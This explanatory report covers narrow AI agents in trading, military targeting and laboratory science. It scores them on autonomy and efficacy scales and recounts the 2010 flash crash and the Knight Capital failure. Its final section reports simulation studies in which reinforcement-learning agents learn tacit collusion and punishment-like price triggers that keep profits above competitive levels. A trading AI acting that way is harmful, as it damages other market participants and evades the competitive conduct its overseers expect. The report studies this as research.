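# Narrow AI agents in finance, military targeting and scientific research

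## What a narrow agent is and how its power can be measured

A narrow AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by acting in one domain and cannot apply its skills in others. Fund managers use such systems to buy and sell shares, armed forces use them to propose targets, and chemists use them to choose the next experiment. Despite their narrow range, some of these systems can move large sums of money or contribute to a death.

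A narrow agent differs from other narrow software in that it can act on its conclusions itself. Suppose two trading programs study the same prices and both conclude that a fund should sell 50,000 shares this afternoon. The first displays the conclusion to a trader, who may follow it, change it or ignore it. The second sends the orders to the exchange. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) draws nearly the same contrast, between a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The two programs' calculations may be identical, but only the second program can move the market on its own, so a program's power can't be inferred from its skill.

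### How an agent works

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives the classic definition of an agent in computing, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. An effector can be a motor or a line of code that submits an order. An agent runs in a loop. It observes its environment, such as the current price and the number of shares left to sell, then chooses an available action, such as selling 200 shares or waiting. The action changes the environment, if only slightly, and the next observation reflects the change.

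This definition is so broad that a thermostat satisfies it, as *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out. Newer definitions are stricter, but they differ. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two of them. OpenAI means systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a large language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's definition would exclude a share-trading program with no language model, however much money it controlled.

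To select an action, a system needs some standard of better and worse. Designers usually supply one as an objective function, a number that the system should make as large or as small as possible. For the selling program it might be the total money that the shares bring in. Some programs then follow rules that a person wrote with this number in mind. Others use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. After each action the system receives a reward, again a number, and it gradually adjusts its rule for matching actions to situations so that the total rises. If *r*₁ is the reward after the first step and *r*ₙ the reward after the last, the quantity to maximise is

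*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

often with later rewards counted at a discount.

The action with the largest immediate reward does not always lead to the largest total. In an invented example, a program has two steps in which to sell 1,000 shares, and its reward at each step is the money it receives. If it sells everything in the first step, its selling pushes the average price down to $9, and the rewards are 9,000 and 0. If it sells half in each step, the average price is $9.60, and the rewards are 4,800 and 4,800. A program that maximised its immediate reward would take the 9,000, while one that learned from the total would come to hold half the shares back and collect 9,600. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), counts this as a minimal form of planning, because the system has learned to favour an action for what it makes possible later.

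An objective function does not by itself make a system an agent. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers trained it to minimize prediction error, so it has an objective, and it is narrow because it is of no use outside molecular structure. But it has no feedback loop. It receives a sequence, returns a structure and stops, and its output does not affect its next input. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that people do not usually count AlphaFold as an agent, because it takes no action beyond prediction. They do count a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, checks for dust and switches itself on and off, though only as a low-grade agent. The vacuum cleaner is much less advanced engineering, so calling a system an agent does not mean it is more sophisticated. If a laboratory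 connected AlphaFold to a robot that makes proteins, and to a program that used the measurements to choose the next protein, the whole assembly would be an agent even though AlphaFold itself had not changed.

### The dispute over the word "agency"

The philosopher Luciano Floridi defends a wide use of the word "agent", though some philosophers object to applying it to any of these machines. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything, and gives reinforcement learning as the example. Unlike a sea wave, which also affects the world, a system that learns from reward can learn to improve its effects. On Floridi's account, it needs no intelligence to do this.

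The older view in philosophy ties agency to intention. When a woman opens the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside, the want and the belief together explain and cause her movement. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, observe that nobody has shown AI agents to have such mental states, which suggests that they lack something basic to genuine agency. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) requires more, namely an intention of one's own, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. Present systems fail that standard because their purposes come from outside and developers chose to include any randomness in their behaviour. Enactivists, whose position Fourie (2026) summarises in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, go further and ground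 agency in the organisation of living things. They hold that an agent must mark its own boundary and have standards set by its own survival, which a trading program does not have.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier (2023) challenges both halves of Floridi's phrase. He denies that language models lack intelligence and doubts that they are agents, and he proposes reserving the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to".

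The fact that a system's purposes come from outside is weak evidence that it isn't an agent. Employees also work towards goals that somebody else set, and a driverless car given a destination still has to plan how to get there. Whether an agent needs beliefs is a harder question. Dung handles it by treating "acting for reasons" as only one of five dimensions of agency, alongside goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning, so a system can score high on some and zero on others. The test case is model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system represents what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, then picks the action with the highest expected value. The philosopher Patrick Butlin holds that such a system already acts for reasons, because it acts on facts that count in favour of what it does. Dung replies that this is only a more demanding kind of goal-directedness.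 The traditional notion of acting for reasons also requires beliefs, and probably the ability to reflect on one's reasons and reject them.

*Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) describes a possible incentive to persuade the public that a model is "agentic", since blame can then shift from the company to the model. This practical worry is fair, but it depends on conflating two senses of the word. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "agent" in a functional sense that requires no human-like mental states. For example, a robot can cross a room and do complicated things there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. This sense is enough for measuring what a program can do to a market, and it gives no reason to excuse the firm that deployed the program.

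### Four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose framework also appeared in *Nature* in 2026, rate an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without direction or approval from a person. Efficacy is how much it can change its environment, and how much that environment matters. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to many aims that the system must balance, and generality is the range of tasks and domains in which it performs well. The four scores make up the system's agentic profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the autonomy scale from the one that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. In the table below, the "principal" is the person or group for whom the system acts.

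| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal, so no agent | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task alone; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, reached fairly directly | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives |
| 2 | Does several tasks; the principal must stay ready to take over | One goal, reached by a complicated series of actions | A family of similar tasks, such as board games |
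| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal supplies the critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them directly | Several domains that call on different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances; the principal covers the others | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human mental work |
| 5 | Does everything with no oversight | Also sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All of them |

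The generality scale builds on a 2024 paper by Morris and colleagues, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They call a system narrow if its designers made it for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. How well a system performs is a separate question for them, which they answer by comparison with skilled adults. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the best human players, is narrow on the first count and "virtuoso" on the second, a level that demands performance at the 99th percentile. So narrow has never meant weak. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the two-way split with degrees, and a narrow agent falls at G.1 or G.2. (A large language model that a company assigns to a single job is a different case, because the job is narrow and the model is not.)

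Efficacy combines judgements of an agent's degree of impact and the kind of environment it acts in. The agent may only observe, have a minor and local effect, cause substantial and lasting change (intermediate impact), or come close to full control (comprehensive impact). A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and an operator can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, it acts on tangible things directly.

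| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Minor | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

The rule behind the table is plain addition. Number the three degrees of real impact from 1 (minor) to 3 (comprehensive), and the three environments from 1 (simulated) to 3 (physical). For any agent that can act at all,

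E = impact + environment − 1.

One step up in environment therefore counts as much as one step up in impact. No measurement supports this equal weighting, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as heuristics whose weights may need adjusting. They mention "empowerment" as one candidate for a proper measure of impact. It is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far an agent's actions can shape what it will later observe. Empowerment would measure how much control an agent has, but not how important the things it controls are.

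Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo the profile A.3, E.1, GC.2, G.1. It picks its moves without supervision, but people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. Its one goal is to maximize its probability of winning, which it pursues over a long series of moves. The efficacy score is debatable, and two careful people could easily differ by a point or two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit AlphaGo with complete mastery of its domain, which could count as comprehensive impact in a simulated environment and so justify E.3. They settle on E.1 because the rules confine AlphaGo and it can affect only the result of a game.

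A Waymo self-driving car scores A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. It drives without human control, although staff monitor it remotely and it may ask for help in unusual situations. It has to reach a destination while planning a route, avoiding obstacles, obeying traffic law and balancing speed against safety and comfort. Its actions have real consequences for passengers and other road users, and few are reversible. The car scores one level higher than AlphaGo in generality and three levels higher in efficacy. ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chat model that could discuss almost any subject, has higher generality than the car (G.3) but much lower efficacy (E.2), because its text affects the physical world only through the people who read it. A few hand-picked cases cannot show how common this pattern is, but the car does show that a narrow agent is not necessarily harmless.

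### Three systems scored

The scales extend easily to systems that trade, propose targets or run experiments. The scores below are for a typical system of each type and are this report's own, not Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | A.4 | E.3 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Target-nomination system | A.3 | E.3 | GC.1 | G.1 |
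| Self-driving laboratory | A.4 | E.3 | GC.3 | G.2 |

An execution algorithm splits a large order into small trades and times them. A trader chooses the stock, the quantity and the deadline, and the algorithm places every trade unaided, so it scores A.4. It has one goal, to complete the order cheaply, and needs many steps to reach it. Its efficacy is harder to score because a live market fits none of the three environments. The market isn't mediated, since nobody stands between the order and the exchange, but nothing tangible moves either. Here the market counts as physical, because the effects are direct and no one can simply reset them. The impact counts as minor, because an ordinary order shifts one price slightly and briefly. Classing the market as mediated would give a score of E.2. A very large order might merit E.4.

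A target-nomination system proposes people or objects for attack. It sifts the data and ranks the candidates on its own but leaves the critical decision to a person, which matches A.3. If that person accepts whatever the system proposes, its autonomy in practice is higher than its official level. Because the system acts through that person, its environment is mediated. An attack does permanent damage, so the impact is at least intermediate, and together these give E.3. The system has a single, direct goal, which is to rank candidates by a number.

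In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists set the range of the search in advance, and staff refill supplies and clear faults. The environment is physical because the system handles real substances, but its impact is minor because it uses small amounts inside one room. Designing an experiment, running it and analysing the result are separate subgoals, and they are also separate but closely related tasks.

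All three systems score E.3, even though a share order, a list of people to bomb and a rack of samples carry different stakes, so the score is not a reliable measure of danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the environment half of the score to reflect what matters for human life and well-being, but their three columns record only whether the environment is real and whether a person stands between the agent and its effects.

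Dung would score the target-nomination system very differently. In Dung's account, a system lacks even minimal efficacy if it only presents information that a person then acts on. This puts both the target-nomination system and the program that only recommends trades at the bottom of the scale. The mediated column seems a better guide for such systems, because the officer who approves a strike chooses from names the software has already selected.

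### What the scales leave out

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge in a footnote that adding speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility could improve the efficacy table. These omissions are serious for narrow agents. For example, a program that sends one order an hour and a program that sends a thousand in the time a supervisor needs to read one can both be rated A.4, but the supervisor has a chance to step in between orders only with the first.

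A profile also leaves out the number of copies. It describes one system, but firms may run the same program, or close variants of it, many times over. If each copy sells a little when the price falls by one per cent, each has a minor impact, but together they can push the price down by another one per cent, which makes them sell again. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel remark that efficacy rises steeply once a service with hundreds of millions of users adopts an agent, but the table has no place to record this.

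The definition of a physical environment considers reversibility only for the environment as a whole. A fund can buy back shares that its algorithm sold by mistake, usually at a loss, and a laboratory can throw away a spoiled sample, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong house. The four scores also don't reflect error rates, so an agent that produces target lists gets the same scores whether one name in a thousand is wrong or one in ten.

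## How execution algorithms trade, and the failures of 2010 and 2012

Execution algorithms exist because a large order can worsen the price it gets. An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, called the order book. At a given moment, it may hold bids for 300 shares at $10.00, another 500 at $9.99, and so on downwards. A fund that tries to sell 100,000 shares at once uses up the highest bids and sells the rest at lower prices. If it sells in small pieces, new buyers have time to arrive between them, but the fund holds its shares for longer, and the price may fall for an unrelated reason before it sells the last piece.

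### Price impact against price risk

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, turned this dilemma into a number that a computer can minimise. They define the cost of a sale as the difference between what the holding was worth at the starting price and what the seller actually receives. Selling adds to the cost in two ways. Each trade uses up the nearest bids and briefly gets a worse price (temporary impact), and other traders who notice the selling lower their bids for the rest of the sale (permanent impact). Meanwhile the price wanders at random, which makes the final cost uncertain without changing its average. The best schedule is the one that minimises

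E + λV

where E is the expected cost, V is the variance of the cost (its average squared distance from E), and λ is the weight that the seller puts on risk. E and V depend on the market and the schedule, but λ depends only on how much uncertainty the seller will tolerate.

The invented program in the previous section, which had 1,000 shares to sell in two steps, shows how λ can reverse a decision. Suppose the price was $10 when it began. Selling everything in the first step brought in $9,000, so it cost $1,000 and carried no risk because nothing was left to sell. Selling half in each step brought in $9,600 on average and cost $400, but 500 shares had to wait. If the price typically moves by 50 cents between steps (one standard deviation), the wait adds a variance of (500 × 0.5)² = 62,500. A seller with λ = 0.001 scores the two-step sale at 400 + 0.001 × 62,500 = 462.5 and prefers it to the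 immediate sale, which scores 1,000. A seller with λ = 0.01 scores the two-step sale at 1,025 and narrowly prefers the immediate sale.

Almgren and Chriss also solve for the schedules between these extremes. If temporary impact grows in proportion to the speed of selling, the best schedule starts fast and tapers off, at a pace set by

κ ≈ √(λσ²/η)

where σ is the volatility of the price and η is the strength of the temporary impact. With no deadline, the holding shrinks by about 63 per cent in a time of 1/κ. A cautious seller or a jumpy price makes κ larger and the sale quicker, while a thin market, in which each trade does more damage, slows it down. Only a seller who is indifferent to risk should use equal slices. Anyone else can start a little faster and remove a good deal of variance for very little extra cost.

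The formula for κ does not include the size of the order, so a fund with ten times as many shares would sell them over the same period, ten times as fast. Almgren and Chriss admit that this is counterintuitive. It follows from their assumption that impact is proportional to trading speed, and they suggest using a higher η for very large orders.

Other traders in the model lower their bids by a fixed amount for each share sold, and they never panic or leave the market. Price movements are also independent of one another. Under these assumptions, nothing that happens during the sale gives a reason to revise the plan, so a program can work out the whole schedule before its first trade. Almgren and Chriss knew that an unforeseen event could change the model's parameters partway through the sale, and they advised watching the market and reacting quickly if that happened.

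### Selling a fixed share of the volume

A simpler kind of program sells a fixed percentage of the market's trading volume, without estimating volatility or impact. With a target of 9 per cent, it counts the contracts traded in the last minute and tries to sell 9 for every 100. It therefore sells faster when the market is busier, which looks prudent because heavy trading usually means many people are willing to buy.

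Volume, however, counts how often contracts change hands, and the same contract can change hands many times without anyone wanting to keep it. Suppose ordinary investors trade 910 contracts a minute among themselves and the program sells them another 90. That is 9 per cent of the total of 1,000, so the program continues at the same speed. Now suppose some fast-trading programs start to buy every contract it sells and pass each one among themselves ten times within the minute. The table shows the next four minutes, rounded to whole contracts.

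| Minute | Program sells | Extra trades among fast programs | Total volume | Program's share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 900 | 1,900 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 171 | 1,710 | 2,791 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 251 | 2,510 | 3,671 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 330 | 3,300 | 4,540 | 7.3% |

By the fourth minute the program is selling almost four times as fast, although ordinary investors are trading as much as before. If *p* is the target and each contract changes hands *m* more times after the program sells it, then every contract sold in one minute adds *p*(1 + *m*) contracts to the program's sales in the next minute. In this example that is 0.09 × 11 = 0.99, just low enough for the selling to level off eventually, at 8,190 contracts a minute. With twelve extra trades instead of ten, it is 1.17, and the selling accelerates until the order runs out.

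### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the 2010 crash is *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, with staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's description of the afternoon at length and add their own analysis of trading records from more than 15,000 accounts.

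At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices were already volatile that day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were growing scarce. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm that had made similar trades for decades, and calls the order basically unremarkable. According to regulators, though, it produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

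The fund's algorithm had a target of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to Nautilus, the fund wanted to finish before the market closed at 4 p.m., and selling at an even pace would have meant about 850 contracts a minute. Over the first 13 minutes, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, or nearly 2,700 a minute.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second and hold very little for long, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought E-minis while selling a fund that tracks the S&P 500, or the shares themselves, to profit from small price differences, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon wanted to sell what they had bought. They repeatedly sold contracts to one another, and volume rose. According to CNNMoney's (2010) account of the joint report, the algorithm responded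 to the higher volume by sending more sell orders.

By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini order book, less than 1 per cent of the amount at the start of the day. According to a letter in the SEC's files, the E-mini then fell 12.75 points, roughly 1 per cent, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. Stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, caused nearly half of that fall in five thousandths of a second.

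That fall triggered a circuit breaker at the exchange, which stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its earlier level. But disruption kept spreading among individual shares after the E-mini steadied. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its worst, which briefly wiped out about $1 trillion of market value.

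### What caused the crash

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected at once to blaming a single order. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and that the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

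The algorithm's low share of volume, 1.3 per cent, is weaker evidence than it seems that its order had little effect. In the invented example above, the program is the only new seller and still accounts for under 5 per cent of the first minute's trading, because the fast programs inflate the total. A better comparison is with the imbalance between investors who were reducing their positions and those who were building them up. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the first group sold 33,944 more contracts than the second group bought during the 13 minutes of decline. The algorithm sold about 35,000 in the same period, roughly as many as the whole imbalance. This doesn't prove that the order caused the crash, since other people were selling too and some buyers had withdrawn.

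CME Group's stronger point is that the price rose after the pause even as the algorithm sold its last 40,000 or so contracts under the same rule. The rule was therefore dangerous only when there were too few buyers, a condition the algorithm had no way to detect.

High-frequency traders are the other obvious possible cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues picked out the 16 busiest accounts among those that traded constantly but kept their holdings small, and tested whether the second-by-second link between their trades and price changes was different during the crash. The link hardly changed for these accounts as prices fell, but it did change for slower traders of a similar type. Together the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of the fund's order, so they could not have absorbed it. Shortly before the pause, they sold off about 2,000 contracts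 as the price fell further.

The high-frequency traders did not start the selling, but the finding that their behavior "did not change" does not fully clear them of blame. A program that always sells its holdings quickly, which is harmless when there are willing buyers, makes things worse when there are none. The traders' usual habits also created much of the volume that the fund's algorithm wrongly treated as demand.

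In 2015 the US government named another culprit, the London-based trader Navinder Sarao. It accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not settle what caused the crash. The data that Kirilenko and colleagues used cannot settle it either, because they contain only completed trades. A study whose abstract is reproduced in beSpacific's *The Flash Crash* examined the entire order book, including cancelled orders, at millisecond intervals. It concluded that the government's claim about Sarao's part in the crash is highly unlikely to be right, although it attached strong caveats to any statement about causes.

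In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen look instead at the links between markets. They present what they call suggestive evidence that the traders who normally keep the E-mini's price in line with similar investments elsewhere stopped doing so. These traders buy where the price is low and sell where it is high, so a seller in one market usually benefits from buyers in all the others. Once they stop, the seller has only the local buyers, and a large order becomes extremely costly. This is compatible with the regulators' account, in which the same kind of trader carried the selling into the stock market, if these traders did so early on and then withdrew.

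Most of these accounts explain different parts of the afternoon, so it would be a mistake to choose only one. The fund's order explains where much of the selling came from, while the fast traders' small holdings and the broken link between markets help explain why there were so few buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner at the time, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The case against Sarao is the weakest of the explanations on present evidence.

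### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The second failure, at Knight Capital in 2012, did not require a large order. Knight was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until each parent order was filled. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back almost a decade. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

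Until 2003, SMARS used a function called Power Peg, which included a counter that added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg that year but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. If activated, Power Peg would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

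In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to begin on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete at the same time. From 27 July a technician copied the new code onto the eight SMARS servers in stages, but missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed.

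The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when an internal system began sending a group of Knight's staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it had no way to pass this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.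 In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Senior staff saw unusual positions build up at the opening. The positions went into an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block an order. Its monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and orders arriving at those servers then set off Power Peg there as well.

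The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that Knight lost more than $460 million and was pushed to the edge of bankruptcy. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million, less than 3 per cent of the loss, in its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after real trading resumed, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

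### A bad rule and an unwanted program

The fund's algorithm worked as instructed, selling 75,000 contracts at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. The mistake was in the instructions, which were sound only if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. Better testing of the code would have revealed this only if it had included a market where programs traded mostly with one another. A cap on contracts per minute or a minimum price would have limited the harm even if nobody had foreseen the cause.

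Nobody at Knight had chosen this behaviour. Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, and the rule that was supposed to stop it no longer worked. The SEC suggested ordinary remedies. A second technician could have checked the servers, and SMARS could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. That comparison would have caught Knight's error almost immediately, but it would not have detected a problem in 2010, because the algorithm sold exactly the 75,000 contracts the fund had ordered it to sell.

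Some failures involve both. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2021) describes a trading system that reached its maximum permitted loss one day in September 2019 and automatically started another program to reduce its positions. The firm had intended this second program as a safety measure for such cases, but it used delayed data, so it repeatedly bought and sold too much and abruptly moved the prices of crude oil and petrol futures. The firm had applied no checks to the program before its orders reached the market.

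Neither the fund's algorithm nor Power Peg learned anything. Both applied rules that people had written in advance, and they applied them the same way throughout. The fund's algorithm kept its 9 per cent target however far the price fell, and Power Peg followed the same rules through four million trades. Because the rules were simple, investigators could read them afterwards and work out why each program had acted as it did.

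## How trading agents learn, and whether they learn to collude

People wrote the rules that failed in 2010 and 2012, but a trading agent that uses reinforcement learning works out its own rule from the profits it makes, so it may end up with one that nobody intended. Economists worry that several such agents, each trained only to raise its own profit, will learn tacit collusion, setting prices or making trades that keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations, mostly of shops rather than traders.

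### A table of values

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state *s* (a situation it can be in) and a column for each action *a*. The cell Q(*s*,*a*) holds an estimate of all the profit that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards. The numbers start out arbitrary. After every action, the agent updates one cell:

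Q(*s*,*a*) becomes (1 − α)Q(*s*,*a*) + α[profit + δ max Q(*s*′,*a*′)]

Here *s*′ is the next state, and max Q(*s*′,*a*′) is the highest value in that state's row. The learning rate α sets how much weight the newest experience gets relative to the old estimate, and δ discounts later profit.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the cell's old value is 10, the action earns 0.6, and the best value in the next row is 11. The new experience is worth 0.6 + 0.95 × 11 = 11.05, so the cell becomes 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 11.05, or about 10.16. Q-learning is slow because each step updates only one cell, in this case by about 0.16.

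Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest value in its row, but occasionally it picks one at random to check whether its low estimates are right. Designers usually reduce this random exploration towards zero as training goes on. An action with a mistakenly low value can then keep that value permanently because the agent no longer tries it, and much of the dispute about collusion depends on this effect.

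### Measuring collusion

Suppose an asset in an invented market normally costs $100. Two traders know that it will be worth $106 by the evening, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. If they compete, each buys 200 shares. The price reaches $104, they make $2 a share, and their joint profit is $800. Neither can do better by changing its own order alone. If each buys only 150, the price stops at $103 and they make $900 between them, the most that any pair of orders can earn. But this restraint is hard to sustain, because a trader who bought 225 while the other stuck to 150 would make about $506 instead of $450.

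The collusion index places an observed profit between these two extremes:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If a pair of agents would make $800 by competing and $900 as a perfect cartel, a pair that made $875 would score (875 − 800) / (900 − 800) = 0.75. That is a high score, even though the pair earns only 9 per cent more than it would by competing. The index measures how far the agents have moved towards monopoly, and the money at stake depends on the market.

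### The pricing experiment of 2020

The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues started most of this research with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two firms that sell similar products and set prices simultaneously, each choosing from 15 prices. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each agent's table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells to fill. According to Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the agents needed about a million periods to settle. Their index was then about 0.85, which in this market means profits more than 40 per cent above the competitive level.

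Calvano's team then forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both prices rose back to their earlier levels. The team interpreted this as a "reward-punishment scheme", the classic way to hold a cartel together, in which firms don't undercut each other because they expect doing so to start a price war. On this interpretation, the agents had learned the scheme without communicating.

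Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the pattern in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* by training 1,024 new pairs of agents in the same simulated market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The average price was about 1.78 before one agent in each pair was forced to cut its price. The rival's price then fell by 0.30 on average, and prices typically recovered in about five periods. Reproducing the pattern does not establish whether punishment explains it.

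### Informed traders in a simulated market

Shops can see each other's prices, but a trader sees only a market price that combines everyone's orders, so coordination should be harder in a securities market. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether learning agents could coordinate despite this.

Their market has a new short-lived asset in each period, such as an option about to expire. Informed speculators know what it will be worth at the end of the period. Noise traders buy and sell at random. "Information-insensitive" investors buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, whatever the news. Pension funds that hedge a risk and hold to expiry are one example. A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed which order, and sets a price that keeps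 its own holdings and its pricing errors small.

Dou and colleagues used Q-learning agents as the speculators, with two agents in the main experiments. Each agent's state consisted of the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session only when no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. Sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

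The agents made more than competitive profits at every level of noise Dou and colleagues tried, most clearly when there was either very little noise or a great deal. Goldstein's later summary, *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), treats the middle of the range as free of collusion, but in the working paper the index is only lower there. When there was little noise, the index averaged about 0.75 and profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, close to the two invented figures above.

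In markets with little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the agents learned a price-trigger strategy. They held back as long as the last price had moved only moderately with the asset's value. After a larger move, they traded aggressively for a period or two, and both lost money. Both market conditions matter because they make the other agent's trading visible in the price. Heavy noise would hide it. With few information-insensitive investors, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders it receives, so speculators have to trade cautiously to protect their information, and the price is again a poor guide to who did what.

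The agents learned this by trial and error, without reasoning about each other. Early in training, when both trade largely at random, aggressive orders earn the most, so both tables assign them the highest values. Once both agents consistently trade aggressively, profits fall, and so do the values of aggressive orders. Eventually, cautious orders have the higher value in the rows that follow a moderate price move. Both agents then choose them, which produces another moderate price move and brings them back to the same rows. In the rows that follow a large move, aggressive orders still have the higher value. The outcome resembles a threat, although neither table contains anything about the other agent's intentions.

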